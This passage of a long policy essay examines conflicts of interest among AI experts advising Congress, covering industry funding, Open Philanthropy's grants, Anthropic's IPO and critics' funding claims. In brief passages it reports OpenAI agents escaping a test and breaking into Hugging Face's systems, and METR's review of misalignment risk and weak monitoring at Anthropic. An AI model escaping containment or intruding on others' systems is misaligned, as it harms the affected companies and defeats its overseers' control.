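The two acknowledged that the four elite departments they studied are not typical, and that they could not prove companies meant to influence academia. They worried that professors who need grants will adjust their questions to suit a sponsor without anyone intending it. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had once interned at Google, which would have counted as an industry tie in his own study.

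People who repeat these figures tend to overstate what they cover. Princeton CITP's 2022 blog post *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* states that 84% of computer science professors receive at least some industry funding. That is apparently the 84% in the table, which covers only four departments, leaves out the unknowns and includes past jobs. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, cite a finding that 59% of papers on AI's social effects in top AI journals had an author with ties to large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla's 59% was 10 of 17 opinion pieces in *Nature* and *Science*, which are general science journals.

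### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Gnewuch and Ruas also did their own count of funding acknowledgments in nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. In 2022, 9% of papers listed funding from a company, down from 11% in 2020. From 2018 to 2022, companies supported about 10% of papers, while public bodies and nonprofits supported about 51%. These figures are minimums, because they include only the funding that authors chose to acknowledge.

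In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on language technology. About 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and more than a third did in 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg count every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but add that a conflict is not necessarily a problem.

A critic can therefore cite 9%, 28% or 97%, depending on whether the measure is industry funding of a paper, industry co-authorship, or whether a professor has ever had any tie to a technology company. None of these figures is a percentage of congressional witnesses.

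A count from a neighbouring field, social media research, comes closer to what a committee would want to know. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for funding from, joint work with, or jobs at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that were recent enough for the journal's disclosure rules to cover. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of them. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support.

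Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. They could not show that money caused this difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies preferred research on their users to research on their products.

Companies' own AI research may have similar priorities. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it tends to focus on testing models and making them behave as intended before release, and pays less attention to problems such as bias after release. If companies have the same preferences when they give grants to universities, their money probably reduces the share of research on present harms. That would weaken the claim that companies sponsor such research as a distraction.

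### Who pays for present-harms research

Much of the case against company money has come from present-harms researchers themselves. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, lost her job at Google in December 2020 in what Google employees called retaliation. She told VentureBeat that industry heavily influenced AI research conferences and that researchers needed better options than corporate and military funding.

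A year later, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million. Tech Brew (2021) lists the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations among its funders, and DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* adds the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) puts the foundation's grant at nearly $200,000.

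Gebru did not think foundation funding made her fully independent of the technology industry. She wrote in the Guardian that the technology leaders who push out people like her also "control big philanthropy", and that if she antagonised a funder, she would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. DAIR planned to earn more of its income from consulting on AI ethics, which would make it less dependent on foundations, but clients can also have a stake in its conclusions.

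The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI and the companies behind it, has taken no corporate money since mid-2022. Before that, its funders included Microsoft Research and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles nonprofits. AI Now's leaders advised the Federal Trade Commission in 2021, when the institute still took corporate money. In June 2024, its funders were the Open Society Foundations, the Ford and Mozilla foundations, and two organisations founded by Pierre Omidyar, the Omidyar Network and Luminate. The institute says it has never let any funder dictate its research or influence its findings, and that its current grants generally support its broad goals rather than particular projects.

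Data & Society, a research institute in New York, began with a gift from Microsoft, as InfluenceWatch also notes. It publishes a list of its funders for every year since 2013, and Microsoft last appears in 2017. More than five years later, the institute sent the Senate a statement for the March 2023 hearing at which Matheny testified, and its director, Janet Haven, spoke at one of Schumer's AI Insight Forums that December. A laboratory that IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame first appears on the list in 2024.

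The list gives no amounts, so one large donor could matter more than all the rest, and it includes an anonymous donor in 2022, the year before the institute advised the Senate. Data & Society promises in *Our Supporters* to refuse any money that would interfere with its work, but this promise is no better as evidence than RAND's similar ones.

University centres have more mixed funding. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, lists the Knight and MacArthur foundations, the National Science Foundation, and Project Liberty, an initiative of the businessman Frank McCourt. Stanford Politics (2020), a student magazine, complained that Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute and similar bodies were affiliated with, or received money from, the technology companies whose conduct they study.

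There is therefore much better evidence that present-harms institutes depend on foundations than that they depend on companies. Foundations have their own policy aims. Ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, founded a joint programme called Humanity AI. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* promises another $10 million for organisations working on AI and the public interest. InfluenceWatch already attacks Data & Society for its support from "left-leaning foundations". Anyone who objects to Open Philanthropy paying experts who share its concerns should also object to Humanity AI, though an institute with ten possible funders can risk offending one of them.

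None of these lists or counts includes a company payment to Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who asked the Senate in 2023 for a law that would bind private companies. Rumman Chowdhury, who testified to the House that June, had past ties to companies. Hendrix reports that Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, told members she had been a director at Twitter and had founded Parity, a company that audited algorithms for businesses. A rule requiring outside audits would bring such companies more customers, so if she had still owned part of Parity, her conflict would have been more direct than any conflict a foundation grant could create.

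### Company posts and investments of anti-regulation experts

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. In the first paragraph of his statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he identified himself as both a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, where he had worked since 2013. The chairman introduced him by his Meta title (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Open Hearing*, 2023).

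LeCun recommended that companies share AI models openly so that outsiders can test and build on them, which was also Meta's strategy. Meta paid his salary, and a licensing rule that stopped companies from publishing powerful models could have cost it a great deal. LeCun said that his job did not involve developing products or policies, which may be true, but he also wrote that he advised the company on AI strategy.

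LeCun praised the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies, and welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and safety testing. He objected mainly to rules on research and development, which he warned could lead to "regulatory capture" in the name of safety, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he gave a similar warning to Bengio, Russell and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, saying that regulation could leave a few companies in control. Deborah Raji, who focuses on present harms, makes much the same argument about licensing, so the argument can't simply be a product of Meta's interests.

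Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses, took part in Schumer's eighth forum on 6 December 2023. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". He was then managing general partner of AI Fund, an investment firm, which published the statement on its website five days after the forum. A managing partner normally takes a share of a fund's profits, so Ng probably stood to gain personally if regulation stayed light.

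The roster in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Chuck Schumer's Senate office, lists his AI Fund title and identifies Martin Casado as a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Jared Kaplan as a co-founder of Anthropic. The forums were not formal hearings and the House disclosure rule did not apply, but the roster still showed each man's main financial interest.

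A funding disclosure can't reveal an interest that comes later. Aleksander Madry, who is not an anti-regulation expert, testified to the House in March 2023 as an MIT computer scientist. By the December forum he was OpenAI's head of preparedness. The change of job is not evidence that he expected it in March, but a member who wanted to know about his company ties would have had to ask on both occasions.

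Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, is a harder case because her industry tie was less visible. In 2024, she and 16 others published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that lawmakers should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt far-reaching rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the 17 authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. Li had co-founded the AI company World Labs, Joelle Pineau was a vice president at Meta, and Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded AI or data companies.

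An authors' note added to the article in October 2024 states that "several authors have unlisted affiliations", but names neither the authors nor the companies. This is arguably worse for readers than no note, because they now know that a conflict exists but can't judge it. But Casper and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive. The other 12 authors were not on their list. The article also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, which an industry lobbyist would be unlikely to put first.

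At the June 2023 House hearing, Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital testified alongside Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Lux had led the latest round of investment in Hugging Face. Lucas told members about the investment when he introduced the two men, and Farshchi named Hugging Face and two other AI companies in which Lux had invested. Farshchi then asked Congress to fund public computing resources for AI researchers and start-ups, which might benefit companies like these.

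### Policy groups and political money

Think tanks also supply Congress with arguments against regulation. The U.S. Senate's record of one 2023 hearing on AI includes submissions from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, and Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute. The contents page lists their titles and employers but not their employers' donors, and a shared dislike of regulation is not evidence that a company paid for any of the submissions. Rob Strayer, a witness at the same hearing, worked for a trade association of technology companies, so anyone could see whose interests he represented.

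One of the clearest examples of undisclosed company money is an earlier one involving Google. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Eric Schmidt, the company's former chief executive, cited an academic paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. They took the example from the Campaign for Accountability, whose work Google had questioned because Oracle, a rival, paid for some of it. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that critics make the same argument against academics with Google grants. Oracle's funding was a good reason to check the claim about the letter, but it did not make the claim false.

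Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not give money to candidates. According to the Tech Oversight Project's *Coalition Letter* (2026), it had received over $50 million by April 2026 from leaders of OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. It supports a federal law to override state AI laws, which many anti-regulation experts also want. Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner, gave the Senate his views in December 2023. But the letter's complaint is about the super PAC's endorsement of Democratic members of Congress. The letter contains no evidence that the group pays or promotes academics, so a critic who links a particular expert to Leading the Future would have to supply it.

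### The same four premises

The charge about company money rests on the same four premises as the charge against Open Philanthropy's grantees.

| Premise | Catastrophic-risk researchers and Open Philanthropy | Present-harms researchers and companies | Anti-regulation experts and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder has an agenda | Yes, and states it | Yes, but companies differ | Yes, but companies differ |
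| It pays the experts or their institutions | Mostly institutions | Some grants and past jobs | Salaries and company stakes for some; unproven for others |
| Their advice follows the agenda | Often, with exceptions such as Murdick | Mostly not | Often |
| Lawmakers do not know | Grants public but seldom mentioned to them | Some funders public, often without amounts | Known for LeCun and Ng, not for the 2024 article |

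The charge against present-harms researchers is weakest at the third premise. Companies may well have paid for part of a professor's training, but it is hard to see how they benefited if the professor then asks Congress to regulate them. A critic could reply that the professor would have asked for even more regulation without the money, which is possible but can't be tested with the counts made so far.

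The charge against anti-regulation experts with company posts is stronger than the one about philanthropy because these experts stand to gain personally. As far as the grant records show, Matheny and Alstott would not have become richer if Congress had adopted their proposals. LeCun's employer and Ng's fund might have lost money under strict rules. LeCun's ten-year job at Meta is also a serious conflict by the National Academies' criteria.

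Disclosure weakens the charge, though it doesn't remove the conflict. A senator who heard LeCun knew that Meta employed him and could discount his advice at once, so the fourth premise is false in his case and critics have little to expose. The 2024 article is the opposite case, since each author had a smaller role but the disclosure was much poorer.

Company money also comes from many sources. A professor who loses a grant from Google can apply to Microsoft, Amazon or the National Science Foundation, whereas the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had almost no alternative if Open Philanthropy withdrew. Having several possible funders protects a professor's independence only when those funders want different things. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon all oppose a bill, grants from all three give little more freedom than a grant from one. Technology companies were divided over licensing,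 but they might well agree on a bill that would make every company liable for discrimination by its products.

Selection could explain much of the match between experts' views and those of their companies, as it does for Matheny and Russell. Meta may have hired LeCun partly because he already believed in open research, and people who think fears of AI are exaggerated are presumably more likely to start AI companies. They may be entirely sincere, but unlike Russell, they also had a financial stake in being right.

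### Whose worries suit the companies

Catastrophic-risk and present-harms researchers also accuse each other of helping the industry by talking about the wrong danger. According to his own Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark told the Guardian at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 that large technology companies were drawing attention away from existential risk to delay regulation. He compared this to decades of lobbying by tobacco companies.

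AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, makes the reverse accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. It argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from the harm their products already do. It adds that even the nuclear industry, which could cause real catastrophes, always played down its risks.

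Both accounts could be right about different companies. LeCun dismissed the danger while working for Meta, and Sam Altman warned of it while running OpenAI. But people often apply these theories so loosely that nothing a company does could count against them. Leaders who warn of catastrophe are accused of distracting the public from discrimination, and leaders who call such warnings exaggerated are accused of delaying regulation. Applied this way, the theories can't identify which researchers are serving the industry. Neither accusation depends on a payment to any researcher.

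In 2023, the law Venkatasubramanian proposed would have applied at once to products already on sale, while Alstott's proposed computing threshold would have exempted every existing model. A company that wanted to delay expense had reason to prefer discussion of distant dangers. But Alstott's rules might later have stopped it from releasing its most valuable product, a much greater loss than the cost of an audit. So whether a company prefers a focus on present harms or distant dangers depends on how soon it expects to reach the threshold and how likely it thinks Congress is to act.

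The tobacco comparison is popular on all sides. TUN's *Study*, an article on a university news site, reports that Abeba Birhane and her colleagues draw on the histories of tobacco, drug and oil companies to explain how AI companies influence policy. Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess whether similar-sounding pleas for more evidence came from AI politics, a climate sceptic, or a doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965. The exercise is effective, but sometimes the evidence really is thin, and similar wording doesn't show that the speakers share a motive.

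Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. They also explain why it can't yet prove intent. Researchers know what tobacco companies wanted from scientists because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents, including plans to find witnesses for legislative hearings. Abdalla and Abdalla had some leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone", but nothing comparable about professors whom a company had paid to testify on AI.

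The two camps are sometimes on the same side. AI safety organisations signed the Tech Oversight Project's letter against the super PAC Leading the Future, as did groups that work on disability rights and children's online safety. The signatories wanted Democrats to refuse support from the super PAC, which they said would wipe out state laws against harms happening now.

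## The charge that safety experts serve Anthropic's interests

In 2023, critics of Open Philanthropy objected mostly to its beliefs about AI, and treated Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic as a further reason for suspicion. By the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, those shares were worth billions of dollars, and some critics had made them their main objection. These critics argued that researchers warn of catastrophe because the warnings help Anthropic, whose success then pays for more research.

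### How the complaint changed

Mathur (2026) writes in *P(doom)* that Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the term "TESCREAL" in 2023 for seven overlapping philosophies popular in Silicon Valley, including effective altruism.

Funding became part of the charge because Anthropic and the funders of AI safety research came from the same small circle. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, and helped Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees start Anthropic, according to a New York Times article reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). In May 2021 he joined Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, whose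 Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave money to RAND, led the round. Two of the main private funders of AI safety research therefore owned part of Anthropic from its first year.

People also moved between the two organisations. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, now works at Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025) describes his own move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He spent nearly seven years at the funder, largely investigating what it should believe about AI, then left to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

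Jason Matheny had a more direct tie to Anthropic than any other researcher who testified in 2023. That September he joined the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and he left in December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Trustees receive no shares, so he would not have gained from a rise in Anthropic's value. But for three months he helped oversee an AI company while running RAND, which advised Congress on AI. If he had testified in the House during that time, the question about fiduciary positions would have covered his seat on the trust.

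### What the shares are worth

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Times that they did this to avoid profiting personally, but he declined to name the nonprofit. Critics have used estimates to fill the resulting gap in the public record.

The commentator Kevin Bass published the fullest of these on X on 14 September 2026, calling it an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) identified the nonprofit as the Good Ventures Foundation. He wrote that the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that they made up most of the foundation's portfolio. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, also puts the transferred stake at $500 million.

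If the $500 million figure is right, its present value depends on when someone calculated it. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Fortune (2026) gave a valuation of $965 billion in June 2026, and Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company went public at $1.5 trillion.

| If the stake was worth $500 million when Anthropic was worth | Implied share of the company | Value in June 2026 | Value at the flotation |
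|---|---|---|---|
| $61.5 billion | 0.81% | $7.8 billion | $12.2 billion |
| $183 billion | 0.27% | $2.6 billion | $4.1 billion |

Bass's figure is close to the one in the first row, so he apparently scaled up the $500 million by the growth in Anthropic's valuation. Both rows are probably too high, because early investors' percentage shrinks each time a company issues new shares. The value can also change quickly. The offer price was $83 a share, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a close of $88.91 the next day, which would add between $290 million and $870 million to these estimates.

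The public filings don't confirm that Good Ventures holds the shares. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* gives the foundation's tax data up to June 2024, before the transfer. At that point, the foundation had $7.94 billion in assets, and Moskovitz and Tuna were both directors. If it later received shares that grew to $7.7 billion, they would make up about half of its portfolio, so Bass's "majority" is possible but unproven.

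The same filing undermines Bass's more important claim that many of the organisations that fund safety research would fail if Anthropic did. Good Ventures gave away $377 million in the year to June 2024, and its assets at the time, without any Anthropic shares, would have paid for about 21 more years of grants at that rate. According to Longterm Wiki, the couple gave over $600 million in 2025. Even at that rate, the same assets would have lasted 13 years.

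### Where the grants go

Good Ventures has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Kindora, a website that compiles foundations' tax filings, lists 50 recent Good Ventures grants, each about $1.5 million or more. The largest are $10.5 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $9.4 million for a campaign for mosquito nets in Nigeria. Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley received $2.5 million, RAND received $4.5 million in two grants, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $3.8 million in two grants for research on trends in AI and computing.

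Good Ventures could easily have paid for all of these grants out of Moskovitz's older wealth from Facebook, so the grants don't show that money from Anthropic shares reached any university. The shares may still have made the foundation more willing to spend, because a donor who expects billions more can afford to give more now.

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI models are dangerous, is central to Bass's case. He noted that Amodei had proposed it as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models, and concluded, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." That is wrong if it means Anthropic pays for the evaluations. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for them, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received Open Philanthropy grants in 2022. But METR's largest announced grant, about $17 million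 in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. METR is not on Kindora's list, though it could have received a smaller or earlier grant.

METR has two conflicts of interest that don't depend on who owns Anthropic shares. It needs companies to give it access to unreleased models, and a company that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating. It might also grow if Congress required outside evaluations.

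Redwood Research, another nonprofit, has a clearer link to the funder. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). So a funder whose founders had backed Anthropic was funding an investigator of Anthropic's main rival. This could make Redwood too hard on OpenAI, or too gentle with Anthropic in a similar case. OpenAI evidently didn't think the grant disqualified Redwood, even though it had more reason than anyone to avoid an investigator who served Anthropic's interests.

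Bass also accused the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters who cover AI, of promoting "AI Doom" with money from METR's funders. Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a similar accusation in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. "Allies" is a vague word for a donor who is also an early investor and wants the company to slow down. Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, has examined the same money with some irony. Its article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* presents Coefficient's service for donors of over $250,000 a year as a tempting offer to newly rich effective altruists with little free time.

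### The coming donations

The flotation may link Anthropic to researchers much more directly than Moskovitz's shares did. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard. Many employees also plan to give, but cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. The other is the OpenAI Foundation, which has the same conflict of interest more obviously, because it owns a large part of OpenAI.

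Anthropic is also setting up its own fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and perhaps more as the company's value grows. At the flotation price, that stake was worth about $75 billion. The company will own the fund outright and has promised that none of the shares will pay for lobbying or political giving. But federal lobbying law does not count testimony to a congressional committee as lobbying, so the promise might still permit a grant to an institute whose researchers testify.

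Stan draws the broadest conclusion, that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. If even 2% of that went to AI safety, it would be $800 million a year, compared with the roughly $50 million to $64 million that Longterm Wiki estimates Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety research in 2024.

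Anthropic's share price gives a single researcher only a weak incentive, though. If the Moskovitz shares are worth $12 billion and a professor's testimony somehow raises Anthropic's value by 1%, the shares gain $120 million. If the nonprofit spends 5% of its assets each year, and a fifth of that on AI, its yearly spending on AI rises by $1.2 million, spread over dozens of grantees. The professor would lose much more than her share of that increase if the funder's staff disliked her work and ended her grant. The older complaint, that grantees have reason to share their funder's convictions, therefore describes her position better than the newer one about Anthropic's wealth.

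### The "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the September campaign

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Scribner reports that he also called organisations linked to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", whose demands for tougher rules could weaken the United States against its competitors.

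Sacks claims that strict rules would protect Anthropic from rivals, which is the argument about licensing in a new form. He also claims that the organisations raise their money from the fear they spread. That is true to the extent that donors who fear AI give more to groups that study the danger, but the same applies to nearly every charity, and we can't judge how dangerous cancer is from a cancer charity's dependence on fear of it. By the test he applies to Anthropic, Sacks also has a conflict of interest, because he has invested in AI companies that strict rules might make less valuable.

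The Trump administration took up the attack in September 2026, after a week of public alarm about AI. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt" (Duncan, 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*). Several heads of AI companies then called for slower development.

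On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "The whole thing is a hoax." The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael attacked the movement on Fox News. Mathur recounts that two days later, an X account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump raising his fist, with a caption promising that the United States would "NEVER" be an effective altruist country. Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and that the administration feared losing ground to China and seeing AI-related shares fall.

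The following week a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House. The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline", and used the heading "The Anthropic knot" for the ties between Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband's former philanthropy. The adviser also wrote that the movement puts "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare.

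The memo places Amodei at the foundation of the movement, although two Oxford philosophers started it. The family tie is real, but most of the memo's complaints, as Curi and Caputo describe them, concern abortion, veganism, foreigners and rights for digital minds. These complaints attack beliefs, as do nearly all of the officials' public remarks. The detailed argument about shares and grants came from people outside the government, such as Bass. Curi and Caputo do not report that the memo named any academic witness.

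Anthropic's leaders reply that they are not effective altruists. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she doesn't "identify with that terminology", and her brother Dario has said much the same. They reject the label more convincingly than the connection to the movement. Pollard recounts that as doctoral students Dario Amodei and his future co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed which charitable causes "could do the most good", which is the movement's central question. Scribner notes that Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. These ties do not show that a professor who shares the leaders' fears is working for the company.

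### How far the links stretch

Some critics have traced funding through so many steps that the link is no longer evidence of influence. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (May 2026) looked at Humans First, a conservative group that wants the government to approve the most powerful models before release. The group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which had early money from Open Philanthropy, and some Trump allies suspected that wealthy donors were hiding behind it. Its leader, Amy Kremer, answered that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and that Humans First had taken none of his money. "I don't know who he is," she said. If her account is right, the funding links Moskovitz to the group's founders but gives her no reason to please him now.

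The same article cites an estimate by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, that the movement had spent $5.9 billion in six years. The Examiner presents this as money spent to shape the debate on AI. The sum spent on AI must be much smaller, because the total includes left-of-centre political causes and nonprofit grants. By comparison, Moskovitz and Tuna's giving to all causes through Good Ventures, including malaria nets, was a little over $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS.

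Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, claims to have found a "premeditated effort" behind an open letter of 28 July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang found that Guidelight's Page Hedley had used an effective-altruist forum since 2015 and had worked for a philanthropy that received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. Hedley also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

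These facts make it likely that Hedley shares the movement's outlook. They don't show a plan, and the letter was a response to an incident at OpenAI that the movement had no control over. The case against Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, is even weaker. Wang points to Adler's donation to a political committee whose main backer gets most of its money from Anthropic, but Adler gave that money rather than received it.

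Wang's best evidence concerns members of Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. In the 2025–26 election cycle, Anthropic ranked second among contributors to Lieu's campaign and first among contributors to Obernolte's. Campaign money goes directly to the person who writes the bill, so a voter has more reason to ask about it than about an old forum account. But a company may also give to members who already agree with it.

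### Replies from the funder and its grantees

Moskovitz and Tuna's main reply is that they gave their shares away. If the nonprofit can't return the money to them, this removes their personal financial interest, but it leaves an institutional conflict of interest, since the causes they support still gain when the shares rise. The co-founders' pledges would remove less of their personal interest, because they would still keep a fifth of their shares, worth $28 billion at the offer price.

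Moskovitz has also publicly taken a position that seems likely to lower the value of the shares. On the day of the flotation, the Times quoted him as saying that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A critic could answer that a slowdown imposed on everyone would benefit a company that is already ahead. Still, an investor who wanted the highest price would probably not have said this on that day.

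The best evidence of independence is work that embarrassed Anthropic. On 20 October 2026, a month before the flotation, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing goals of their own was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had also withheld some evidence from the public version, and that evidence led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

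Although METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, an evaluator that could not risk hurting the share price, as Bass claims, is unlikely to have published such criticism while investors were deciding whether to buy. But Bass also argues that frightening findings create hype for the models. If those findings promote the models and reassuring ones protect the share price, no finding by METR could count against his theory.

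Safety advocates have also opposed Anthropic on legislation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, discusses an AI bill that the company drafted and that leaked in October. He judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. If the safety movement existed to win Anthropic the rules it wanted, its members should have welcomed the bill.

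### The opposite criticism

Other critics think the effective altruism movement is too gentle with AI companies. On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement had grown too close to these companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. A day later, the journalist Alex Shultz (2026, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*) complained that the IPO had made many people in or near the movement billionaires and multimillionaires.

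Sacks thinks ties to Anthropic lead researchers to exaggerate the danger, while Williams thinks the same ties keep the movement from stopping the companies that create it. Both could be partly right. A person who hopes that Anthropic's shares will pay for good causes has reason to want rules that hurt its rivals and to go easy on Anthropic. Such a person might criticise OpenAI more loudly than Anthropic, or favour a law whose details happen to suit Anthropic.

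This kind of bias is harder to see than exaggeration because it consists partly of omissions. Detecting it would require comparing how the same researchers treated similar failures at different companies. METR's review shows that a safety group can criticise Anthropic sharply in public, but one review can't show whether researchers generally treat the companies alike.

Williams's version of the charge also fits the career moves better. A researcher who might want a job at Anthropic, as Carlsmith did, has a personal reason to stay on good terms with the company, regardless of who funds their current work. No disclosure form requires witnesses to report where they hope to work next.

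### Letters and subpoenas

Officials and companies have acted at least three times on suspicions about how AI groups are funded, though none of those three cases concerned Anthropic's shares.

On 21 November 2024, two months after his letter to RAND, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about foreign influence on American AI policy. He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, pointing to its involvement in American policy and asking whether it should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people to register if they do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organisation or individual. Cruz was challenging the centre rather than an academic's testimony, and apparently no public case against it followed.

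The label "foreign-funded" is only partly accurate for the centre, because Kindora lists a $2.5 million grant from Good Ventures, an American foundation, to the centre's New York branch. A committee would have learned little about who paid for the advice it received from the question House witnesses answer about foreign government money.

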